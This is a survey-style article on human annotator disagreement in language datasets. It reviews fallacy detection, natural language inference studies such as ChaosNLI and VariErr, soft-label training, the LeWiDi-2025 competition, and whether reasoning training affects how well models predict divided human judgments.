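Some of the classifier's apparent errors on CoCoLoFa may be correct answers. When it mislabelled a fallacious comment, it chose "none" 76.9% of the time, and the study concludes that it fails at detecting fallacies and not at naming them. Unreliable labels would explain this more simply, since Yeh's two experts also disagreed mostly about whether a fallacy was present, and some comments labelled as fallacies were apparently valid.

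To make an appeal to authority sound, Gemini had to replace the source with a real expert and add no more than the minimum credential. By CoCoLoFa's definition, the new argument can still be a fallacy, like the appeal to Dawkins, so a classifier that flags it may be applying its training labels correctly. But this cannot explain the whole result. If appeals to authority made up an eighth of the new arguments and the classifier flagged every one, it would still have flagged about 53% of the rest.

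### A test with sound lookalikes

Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a competition in which teams test their systems on the same data, used valid Reddit arguments chosen because each resembles a particular fallacy. The CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 26.2% of them as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of Reddit's original valid comments and 42.9% of the new arguments based on Reddit.

In Touché (2026), the best system for detecting fallacies reached an F1 of 0.807. It caught 78.3% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 16.9% of the valid arguments, so it did much more than recognize schemes. Another team's system scored 0.859 for naming which of eight fallacies an argument contained but only 0.751 for deciding whether it contained one, although guessing is easier with two options. The best detection system scored lower on naming, at 0.671, partly because 25 of its answers were missing or invalid.

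Touché also offered versions of the comments rewritten with knowledge of the correct labels. In one example, a writer complains about two unreliable Hondas and calls the whole brand overrated. The rewritten version adds that two cars are "all the proof anyone needs". The best F1 for detection rose to 0.957 on these versions, and a simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.884. Such a classifier cannot follow an argument, so much of the improvement probably came from wording that revealed the label.

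Training a detector on valid arguments that resemble fallacies can reduce false alarms. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) added 703 pairs of similar arguments, one valid and one fallacious, to CoCoLoFa's training data. Singh tested the detector on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit. Many of the valid ones contained phrases such as "experts say". Two annotators labelled 60 of the 300, with a kappa of 0.77. The extra training reduced the share of valid arguments that the detector flagged from 64% to 26.7%. Its F1 on CoCoLoFa's own test set rose only from 86.2% to 86.6%, so nearly all of the improvement was invisible in that score.

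## Textual inference: separating mistakes from real differences in reading

When Yeh's two experts disagreed about whether a comment contained a fallacy, no one could tell from their labels whether one had made a mistake or both had good reasons. Researchers who study natural language inference have developed a way to tell these cases apart. In this task, a reader gets a short premise and hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open (usually called "neutral").

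The best-known collection of such pairs, SNLI, began with captions of photographs. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on training models with ambiguous labels, describes how people read a caption and wrote three hypotheses for it, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A second collection, MNLI, extends the method to letters, fiction, telephone conversations and other texts. Each item in their test sets has labels from five people, and the majority label is the gold label.

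### A dog with a football

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) showed five people a caption about a dog playing with a football and the hypothesis "The dog is happy". Two answered "entailment", assuming that a dog at play is most likely happy. Three answered "neutral" because they thought it hard to say whether a dog is happy.

Both groups understood the caption, but they differ on how certain an inference has to be, and common definitions of the task lead to different labels. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is. A dog can play while in pain, so the logical answer is "neutral". Under a looser definition, which Ido Dagan and colleagues proposed in 2006, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader with ordinary background knowledge would infer that the hypothesis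 is "most likely true". This favours "entailment". Riedler's guidelines required the hypothesis to be "definitely true", which seems to favour "neutral", but people call many things definite that are not logically certain.

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) describes an early dispute over how to define textual inference. Zaenen and her co-authors wanted a precise definition that would separate what a sentence entails from what it merely suggests, and limit how much world knowledge readers may use. Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people, since the aim is to model the inferences they make in practice. Most later datasets followed Manning, so their guidelines leave unclear cases to the reader.

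### More people and more context

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether such disagreements are noise around one right answer. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

For every pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the shape that random errors around one true answer would produce, and the other could have several peaks. A second peak that was only an accident of the sample would not help predict the ten ratings set aside, but the second peak usually did help. Most pairs had only one real peak, but about 20% had a second group of answers that made up more than a fifth of the total. For example, raters split over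 whether swatting something has to be forceful.

These second peaks show that another group of raters would probably split the same way. One of the two answers could still be a mistake, because a sentence that many people misread in the same way would also produce two peaks.

Missing context may also explain the disagreement, since people may fill in unstated details differently. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski built new items by replacing one word in a sentence from Wikipedia. They showed raters either the original word and its replacement, the original and changed sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the changed sentence.

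| What raters saw | Variance of ratings | Advantage of the model with several peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Raters disagreed more when they had more context. In one case, they agreed that "boating" neither implies nor rules out "picnicking". When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group moved to "contradiction" and a smaller group stayed near "neutral". The evidence for real differences in reading is stronger for sentences than for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could make ratings vary more even if raters read the text the same way, and the last column hardly changes between sentences and paragraphs.

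### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. These items make up two of the three parts of their ChaosNLI dataset. They chose only items on which three of the five original labels agreed. Because they wanted to measure the spread of answers, they could not use majority votes to remove careless ones. Instead, they tested the annotators on easy items where at least 95% of people agree. Annotators had to answer five such items correctly before they could take part. One in ten later items was a hidden check, and annotators whose accuracy on these fell below 75% were blocked.

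The new majority differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These were only the items with the closest original votes, so the changes affect about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. One caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The old label was "entailment", by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neutral". If 93% of people would answer "neutral", a panel of five would produce the opposite majority about once in 325 tries, so it should happen about 30 times among 10,000 similar items.

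Other items stayed divided. On whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", the 100 annotators split 50 to 50.

Nie and colleagues then tested several language models of the time. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, where some models did no better than always giving the most common label. Nie and colleagues questioned whether it was still useful to compare models on the divided items. Their own data give a reason to keep some of them:

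| Accuracy against the new majority | SNLI items | MNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 54% | 46% |
| RoBERTa-large, the best model on both | 79% | 64% |
| Majority of another 100 people (200 items per set) | 94% | 86% |

A second group of annotators usually chose the same majority label as the first, so most of these items had a stable majority label that the models failed to predict. The majority label was close to random only for items near an even split.

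Researchers still use ChaosNLI in 2026, for example in *SHALA-LLM*, but the models from 2020 are long out of date. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) found a related pattern with newer models on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. The largest model in each of two families was at or near the top on questions that people answered alike. People often disagreed about whether a post was intolerant, and on that question a middle-sized model in each family came closer to the human split than the largest did. Ruiz and colleagues scored the two kinds of question differently, so the results do not show how much harder the divided questions were.

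### Giving a reason, then judging it

Adding annotators can show that a disagreement is stable, but not whether the minority is mistaken. Gruber and colleagues point out that the labels for a single item can contain both errors and plausible variation. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by asking annotators for their reasons.

The study used 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI items. The annotators were three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. In the first round, each annotator chose one or more labels for an item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. In the second round, at least a month later, all four saw every pair for an item, including their own, without being told who had written it. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, which gave 7,732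 judgments.

A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accept their own reason for it. A separate test is whether at least two of the other three annotators accept a label paired with its reason. In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5".

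| Label | Reason given | Writer's second judgment | Others who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | Rejected | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The text mentions how low the price may be, not how high | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | The text does not give the maximum price | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | 2 of 3 |

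The first reason doesn't connect the premise to the hypothesis, and all four annotators rejected it. The last is harder to classify because its writer withdrew it, presumably after noticing that a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one, but two other annotators found it convincing. It is an error by Weber-Genzel's definition, although it would pass the test based on the other annotators' judgments.

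Over the whole dataset, the second round removed many labels but left much of the disagreement:

| Labels included | Label-reason pairs | Distinct labels, added up over the 500 items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the first round | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Those their writers still accepted | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two others accepted | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 (15%) were errors, leaving 749. Annotators withdrew "contradiction" on 25% of the items where someone had chosen it and "entailment" on 20%, but "neutral" on only 6%, probably because a reason such as "the text doesn't say" is easier to stand by. The remaining labels average 1.5 per item, and since no item can have more than three, at least 125 of the 500 items still have two or more. The rise in alpha to 0.69 is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing labels that other annotators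 reject will nearly always raise agreement.

### Can models find the mistakes?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several ways of ranking the 878 labels from most to least likely to be errors. In the next table, average precision measures the quality of the whole ranking, and a perfect score is 100.

| Ranking based on | Errors among the top 100 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 15 | 14.7 |
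| GPT-3.5 | 21 | 17.6 |
| Datamaps, which tracks a small model during training | 24 | 22.8 |
| How many of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators chose the label | 35 | 32.5 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 42 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4 | 46 | 31.3 |
| How often the other annotators accepted the reasons | 47 | 46.5 |

GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the human judges did, but its ranking was much worse further down. GPT-4 was also given the reasons, which Datamaps and the two label counts did not use. It dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do. *EVADE* (2025) uses four open-weight models both to write reasons for these 500 items and to judge them.

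Of the 100 labels that the other annotators supported least, 53 were not errors by the official definition, because at least one annotator who had chosen the label still accepted their own reason for it. Annotators disagree about which labels are mistakes, just as they disagree about the labels. A model that finds 46 of the errors may predict what the original annotator will retract about as well as another annotator would, which is different from recognizing bad inferences.

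### Do four people approve too much?

One objection to this method is that the same people wrote and judged the labels. They may defend their own answers, and because all four worked from the same guidelines, they may share a bad habit. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the data, and some of their results support the objection.

By their estimate, a typical judge accepted a typical pair about 90% of the time, but judges differed in strictness. The statistical model implies that a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76% of pairs, and one who was more lenient by the same amount would accept about 97%. Annotators differed even more in how often they rejected their own work. By the same calculation, someone reluctant to withdraw answers would reject about 2% of their own, and someone ready to withdraw them would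 reject about 21%. These figures are rough because they come from only four people, but they suggest that a different team could have reported far more or far fewer than 129 errors on the same items.

The odds of annotators withdrawing a reason were also about a third lower on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that people find their own readings of such items coherent even when others disagree. It could equally mean that mistakes are harder to notice when the text is unclear.

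In the method's defence, the annotators rejected or were unsure about 11% of their own pairs, and 17% of all pairs were accepted by fewer than two of the other three annotators. The delay and the missing names also made it harder for annotators to favour their own answers. Chew and colleagues found that certain annotators accepted each other's reasons more often than their general strictness would predict. The researchers read this as evidence of stable differences in interpretation, closer to human label variation than to errors around a single correct label. But they concede that two annotators could also agree because they share a shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences.

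An annotator's decision to withdraw a label is good evidence of a mistake, but a decision to keep it is only weak evidence that the label is right. Judges who had not written any of the labels would provide a better check. A team could also mix in some clearly invalid reasons, much as Nie and colleagues used hidden easy items, and count how many the judges accept.

### The same label for different reasons

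Reasons can also reveal disagreement among people who chose the same label. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons from two datasets, VariErr and LiveNLI, into eight types, such as general world knowledge or the fact that the text does not mention something. LiveNLI comes from *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), in which crowd workers labelled 122 MNLI items and explained each choice as they made it. Two people who sorted the same reasons agreed with kappas of about 0.8.

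When all four VariErr annotators chose the same label, two of their reasons had the same type 76% of the time. For four frequent LiveNLI annotators, the figure was 62%. Not every mismatch is a real difference in reasoning, because each reason was assigned only one type, even if it combined two. But annotators clearly had different habits. One VariErr annotator relied on inferences from general knowledge in 30% of their reasons, and another in 14%.

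An item that appears in both datasets shows how much a majority label can hide. The premise is that an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in the management of agencies, and about what would count as evidence for or against them. The hypothesis is that the hunches were not realistic. These are the answers of the four LiveNLI annotators:

| Label | Reason, in brief |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The text does not say whether the hunches were realistic |
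| Contradiction | The text does not say that the hunches were unrealistic |
| Contradiction | The author gave evidence for the hunches |
| Contradiction | Someone who plans to write about a topic probably knows enough to have realistic ideas about it |

The majority label is "contradiction", by three votes to one, but two of the three reasons given for it do not support it. One is that the text does not say whether the hunches were unrealistic, which would make "neutral" the right label. The claim about evidence is based on a misreading of the premise, in which the author only has ideas about what the evidence would be. The last reason is a fair inference from general knowledge, although it makes the hypothesis unlikely rather than definitely false. In VariErr, three of the four annotators chose "neutral" for the same item, so a model that gave that answer would be counted as right under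 VariErr's majority label but wrong under this one.

### When a picture replaces the text

A photograph contains details that its caption leaves out, so it might settle disagreements between annotators. Riedler and colleagues tested this with 225 SNLI items originally labelled "neutral". Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph, giving a label, a reason and a confidence rating each time. The 21 annotators, most of them not native speakers of English, produced 2,250 annotations.

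After annotators saw the photographs, disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, with no clear change on average. In one item, the caption mentions only a man, a gun and a dog, and the hypothesis is that a hunter is posing with his dog. All five annotators answered "neutral" based on the caption. After seeing the photograph, two still answered "neutral", two chose "contradiction" because the man was shooting and not posing, and one chose "entailment" because the man and dog were clearly hunting. The photograph gave them more information, but they paid attention to different parts of it. This fits Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's result with longer texts.

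The researchers also compared each person's two reasons on the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 of the 850 comparisons, the person kept both the label and the reason, and in another 157 they kept the label but changed the reason. Labels alone would not distinguish these two groups. Average confidence fell only from about 5.4 out of 6 on unanimous items to about 4.7 on items with a three-to-two vote, so low confidence would be a poor way to identify mistakes.

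Riedler and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. The best matched the human majority on 91% of the captions but only 62% of the photographs. However, "neutral" was still the majority answer for most captions, so a model that always gave it would have scored up to 86% on them.

### Scoring an unusual answer

The hunches item shows why a test of reasoning should record the reason for each label. Suppose the gold label is "neutral" and a model answers "contradiction". If the model's explanation is that the text never calls the hunches unrealistic, the answer is an error, because it confuses "not stated" with "false". If the explanation is that an author who writes about a topic probably knows it well, whether the answer is wrong depends on how certain an inference must be, which the guidelines may not have settled. A test that records only labels counts both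 answers as the same mistake, and it gives full credit to a model that reaches the gold label by misreading the text.

Asking for reasons does not remove human disagreement from the score, since judges have to decide which reasons are acceptable. A model can also produce a good reason for an answer it reached in some other way, so judges can assess only the justification it offers. But collecting reasons may take less extra time than it seems. VariErr's annotators spent about 41 hours each on the two rounds, or about 20 minutes per item for all annotators combined. At the median speed of ChaosNLI's annotators on MNLI, collecting 100 labels without reasons for one item takes about 22 minutes.

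## Soft labels: keeping the spread of human answers

VariErr's annotators gave a reason for each label, but most datasets contain only votes. A soft label records the share of votes each answer received. If six of ten people call a step in a model's reasoning valid and four call it flawed, the soft label is 60% "valid" and 40% "flawed". The majority label is "valid", the same as if all ten had agreed.

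### Training on shares

Classifiers and language models also give each answer a probability, so their output can be compared directly with a soft label. The usual measure is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ (share of people who chose an answer) × ln(model's probability for that answer)

The sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose two models both pick "valid" for the step above, one of them with much more confidence.

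| Model's answer | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 95% valid, 5% flawed | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 60% valid, 40% flawed | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Against the soft label, the confident model's loss is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 3.00, or about 1.23. Nearly all of it comes from giving only 5% to an answer that four in ten people chose. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, which is lowest when the probability of "valid" is 100% with the majority label and 60% with the soft label.

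Both models have the same accuracy, so a test needs another measure to tell them apart. The lowest possible cross-entropy on this item is 0.67, and the amount above that minimum (0.56 for the confident model) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) also lists entropy correlation, which measures whether a model is less certain about the items that divide people more.

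### Other ways to use the votes

A team can also train on each vote separately. The step then appears ten times in the training data, six times labelled "valid" and four times "flawed", and the model's average loss is the same as with the soft label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared the two methods on photographs with many votes each. The methods did equally well with all the votes, but separate votes worked better with only a few per photograph. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, cite a large comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues in which both methods beat more complex ones.

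An annotator model predicts how each person will answer. Suppose one annotator calls a step flawed whenever it skips an intermediate result, and the others don't mind. The model can learn this habit, predict everyone's vote on a new step, and add up the predictions to get a soft label. It needs training data with many labels from each person and a record of who gave each one.

An older method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that every item has one true label. It starts with a guess, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each annotator is right or wrong about each kind of item. It then uses these estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Suppose one annotator turns out to be right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The first calls a step valid and the other two call it flawed. If both labels are equally common and the annotators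 err independently, the odds that the step is valid are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1

The method therefore gives "valid" a probability of 80%, although only a third of the votes were for it. The 80% is an estimate of how likely "valid" is to be correct, while a soft label of one third describes how people answered.

A minority of annotators can read a text differently from the rest without being wrong. In Pastor and Oostdijk's project on unstated premises, annotators 1, 2 and 3 labelled two batches of tweets with alphas of 0.69 and 0.75. Annotators 3, 4 and 5 labelled two other batches with alphas of 0.28 and 0.22, and the batches did not differ in topic. Dawid and Skene's method would treat an annotator who often disagrees with the rest as unreliable, whether that person is careless or consistently interprets the text differently.

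Pastor and Oostdijk trained one classifier on majority labels and another on soft labels, which were probabilities from Dawid and Skene's method. On the test tweets, the soft-label classifier found 71% of the arguments with unstated parts and the majority-label classifier found 61%, a difference of only five tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, the soft-label classifier found slightly fewer (65% against 67%), although its macro F1 was higher in both evaluations. The classifiers also used different loss functions, so the gain may not come from the labels. Pastor and Oostdijk call the result preliminary.

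### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

The largest recent test of these methods is a competition called Learning With Disagreements, whose third edition Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for one or more of four datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Items | Annotators | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 4 to 6 |
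| Irony | Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | About 5 |
| Paraphrase | Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| Inference | VariErr's first-round labels | 500 | 4 | One or more per annotator |

The first task was to predict the soft label. For irony and inference, the organizers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. A prediction of 95/5 for a 60/40 item has a distance of 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70. For the two rating scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everyone answers 4, a prediction of 5 has a distance of 1 and a prediction of 6 has a distance of 2.

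Earlier editions used cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, so one annotator's vote can dominate the score if the model gave that answer almost no probability.

The second task was to predict each annotator's own answer. It was scored by the share of wrong predictions for irony and inference, and by the average error as a fraction of the scale for the other two. The table shows the three systems with the best overall ranks. Each cell gives the soft-label score followed by the score for individual annotators, and lower is better for both.

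| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 / 0.156 | 0.422 / 0.289 | 1.200 / 0.119 | 0.449 / 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 / 0.172 | 0.469 / 0.300 | 1.120 / 0.134 | 0.382 / 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.835 / 0.228 | 0.447 / 0.319 | 0.983 / 0.080 | 0.233 / 0.124 |
| Same common answer every time | 1.170 / 0.239 | 0.518 / 0.316 | 3.231 / 0.362 | 0.595 / 0.345 |
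| Random answers | 1.543 / 0.352 | 0.687 / 0.499 | 3.350 / 0.367 | 0.676 / 0.497 |

All three systems first predicted each annotator's answer, then combined the predictions into a soft label. Opt-ICL trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets in which annotators disagreed, then on the competition data. It filled the prompt with as many of the annotator's earlier answers as would fit. DeMeVa gave a language model ten examples from each annotator. The twinhter team trained a much smaller BERT-based model on text-annotator pairs.

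Opt-ICL found that examples of an annotator's past answers greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other personal details hardly helped. Another team, which used a smaller model without such examples, did get better predictions by including nationality and ethnicity.

The systems did much better than the baselines on paraphrases, where the best system's predictions of a person's rating, on a scale from −5 to 5, were off by 0.8 points on average. They barely beat the baselines on irony. The best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. Its distance of 0.422 means that its predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. The irony data came from 506 annotators in nine languages and probably included too little information about each annotator.

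The results on the small datasets are hard to generalize for two reasons. The same four people labelled every item, so the soft labels describe those four and not a wider population. The leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations. An explanation such as "the text doesn't say" almost gives away its label, so a system given the explanations for test items would have had a much easier task. In all four datasets, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions about new people, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge.

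### Does training on checkable answers hide disagreement?

Many reasoning models learn from problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics problems, and get a reward of 1 if their answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this can make a model put most of its probability on a single answer. If a randomly chosen annotator supplies the key for the 60/40 step, always answering "valid" earns the most reward on average, so training favours certainty even though people are divided.

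*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training makes models worse at predicting disagreement. It compared DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives with chat models trained on human feedback and built on the same base models. The chat models answered either immediately or after step-by-step reasoning. Each model read the annotators' guidelines and predicted what share of people would answer "yes" to a question about hate speech, emotion or the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply. Five model sizes, five datasets, and prompts with and without examples gave 50 matched comparisons.

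For each dataset, Ni and colleagues selected 200 items on which the minority had at least a third of the votes. On these items, the reasoning-trained models beat their counterparts in only 18% of comparisons, while step-by-step reasoning helped the chat models in 70% of comparisons. The table gives the average difference between the predicted and actual shares when the prompt had no examples.

| Dataset | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning-trained model |
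|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning-trained models did worse than chat models that reasoned, but on four of the five datasets they did better than chat models that answered immediately. (With examples in the prompt, they lost to the immediate answers on four of five.)

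A model can also score well on these items by hedging. Since the minority always had between a third and half of the votes, a program that predicted 50% for everything would be off by at most 0.167, which is better than every average in the table. A small classifier that Ni and colleagues trained on human votes scored 0.094 on the divided helpfulness items. But on a random sample of 1,000 helpfulness items, its predictions of disagreement had a correlation of 0.003 with the actual disagreement, so it had apparently just learned to give middling answers.

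Results were mixed on the random samples, which are a better test of whether a model can predict which items divide people. The reasoning-trained models came closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons. They ranked items by disagreement better in 40%, which is not significantly different from half. The evidence supports the claim that reasoning-trained models are too confident when people are sharply divided, but not the broader claim that reasoning training harms the prediction of disagreement.

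The cause is also somewhat uncertain, because only the largest model, DeepSeek-R1 itself, learned directly from rewards, while the four smaller ones learned by imitating its output. In a sample of 40 items on which R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions, R1 assumed 85% of the time that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. Making the models reason for longer rarely helped.

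How researchers asked for the prediction mattered more than the model's training. In 98% of comparisons on the divided items, asking a model directly for the share of people who would choose each label gave better predictions than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. A model that correctly predicts the majority answer will give it all ten times, so the counts won't show how divided people were.

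No later study has repeated this comparison, and the models in it are from early 2025. The closest study, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), tested seven open-weight reasoning models on all three parts of ChaosNLI, measuring each model's probabilities before and after it reasoned. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human shares in 19 of 21 cases, usually by a small amount. But on the MNLI items, it lowered the accuracy of five of the seven models.

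Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that another had written. On the MNLI items, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the differences in accuracy, but only 9% of the differences in distance from the spread of human answers. The choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the differences in distance. The reasoning text therefore mostly determines the top answer, while the model reading it mostly determines how the remaining probability is spread. This result is compatible with Ni's, because Chen and colleagues compared the same model at two moments rather than two kinds of training.

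Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately would not solve the problem by itself. Ni and colleagues explain that a model can be 100% sure, correctly, that the majority will say "valid" on an item that 40% of people call "flawed". *SHALA-LLM* noted in June 2026 that methods for handling ambiguous labels had not yet been extended to this kind of reinforcement learning.

### Does soft-label training help?

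The most favourable recent evidence comes from Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They trained small classifiers on either soft or majority labels, kept the rest of the procedure the same, and repeated each run ten times.

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority → soft | KL divergence, majority → soft |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
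| Ambiguous photographs | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

The divergence fell by 13%, 16% and 32%. (Singh and colleagues give 32% as the average, but these figures average 20%.) Simply lowering the confidence of the classifiers trained on majority labels could probably produce part of this improvement. But that would not explain why soft labels also helped the classifiers recognize which items divide people, with the entropy correlation on ChaosNLI rising from 0.13 to 0.28. However, an accuracy of 55% is not far above the roughly 50% from always choosing the most common label, so this is weak evidence about models that can do the task well.

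Collecting more votes also corrects some majority labels, and researchers can mistake this for a benefit of soft labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the two effects using images of digits. About six people judged each image, and the majority differed from the original label on 3% of ordinary handwritten digits and 33% of artificially ambiguous ones. On the ambiguous digits where people disagreed, the strongest of three small networks gained 4.4 points of accuracy from the corrected majority labels and another 4.4 from soft labels. Its KL divergence from the human answers fell from 0.905 with majority labels to 0.479 with soft ones. Soft labels therefore helped more with matching people's uncertainty than with accuracy, but this may not hold for judgments about arguments, which are very different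 from digits.

A model's probabilities can also be useful when it labels data for other research. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three language models label texts for opinion, hate speech and types of protest, then used the labels in statistical analyses. Estimates were more accurate with the full probabilities than with only the top label in just five of nine cases, but in all nine after a correction based on a small sample of human labels.

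### Too few votes, and mistaken ones

A few votes give only a rough estimate of how a population would answer, so Inoshita had to correct for small samples. In training, these errors partly cancel out because soft labels are right on average and a model learns from many similar items.

Chance errors from having few annotators do not cancel out in scoring. If a population is split 60/40 on a step, a model that predicts exactly that split will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the votes of five randomly chosen people. The best irony system in LeWiDi scored 0.422 with about five votes per item, so much of its remaining error may be due to chance. The measure can also give a wrong prediction a better score than a correct one. If 10% of people would call a reply ironic, a correct prediction of 10% has an average distance of 0.24 from five votes, while a prediction of 0% has an average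 distance of 0.20, because all five people usually say no.

One remedy is to get more information from each annotator. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) builds soft labels from a few annotators by using their stated confidence. Pavlovic and colleagues let annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit instead of giving numerical confidence ratings, because people judge their own confidence badly.

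Votes can also be mistakes, and a soft label keeps those along with the real differences in reading. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, remove the unstable part by using people who labelled the same item twice. They assume that each annotator has one answer they would give most often, and gives another with probability f. Someone asked twice will then contradict themselves with probability

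r = 2f(1 − f)

On online comments that split people about 60/40 over whether they were toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.176. The corrected share for the larger side is

(0.60 − f) / (1 − 2f) ≈ 0.65

Most of the disagreement on such comments is therefore stable. (Gordon's own worked example arrives at 54% and 28%, with the rest set aside, which does not follow from this formula.)

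To check the method, Gordon and colleagues found 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most frequent answer as the stable one. Applying the correction to single votes moved the calculated accuracy 27% closer to the accuracy based on stable answers. The method cannot detect a mistake that someone makes every time.

### When a decision needs one answer

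A website has to remove a comment or leave it up, and a reviewer has to accept or reject a reasoning step. Gordon and colleagues argue that a model could predict exactly what share of people would give each answer and still make decisions that many people reject. They calculated what share of annotators would agree with a program that always chose the majority answer, after removing unstable votes. The figure was 99.7% for the meaning of a word in a sentence, 79.5% for the age rating of web pages, and 62.6% for the credibility of articles.

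Soft labels can still improve the decision. Suppose that missing a flawed step is three times as bad as rejecting a valid one. A reviewer should then reject any step with more than a 25% chance of being flawed. If the 60/40 split is a fair estimate of that chance, the reviewer should reject the step. A model that predicts 60/40 would lead the reviewer to do so, but one that predicts 95/5 would not, even though both label the step valid.

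Kang and Mussmann instead keep a single answer for each item but vary the penalty for mistakes. The penalty for choosing the minority answer is the logarithm of (majority votes + 1) / (minority votes + 1), and there is no penalty for choosing the majority answer.

| Votes | Decision | Annotators who disagree with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | Majority | 0% | 0 |
| 10 to 0 | Minority | 100% | 2.40 |
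| 6 to 4 | Majority | 40% | 0 |
| 6 to 4 | Minority | 60% | 0.34 |

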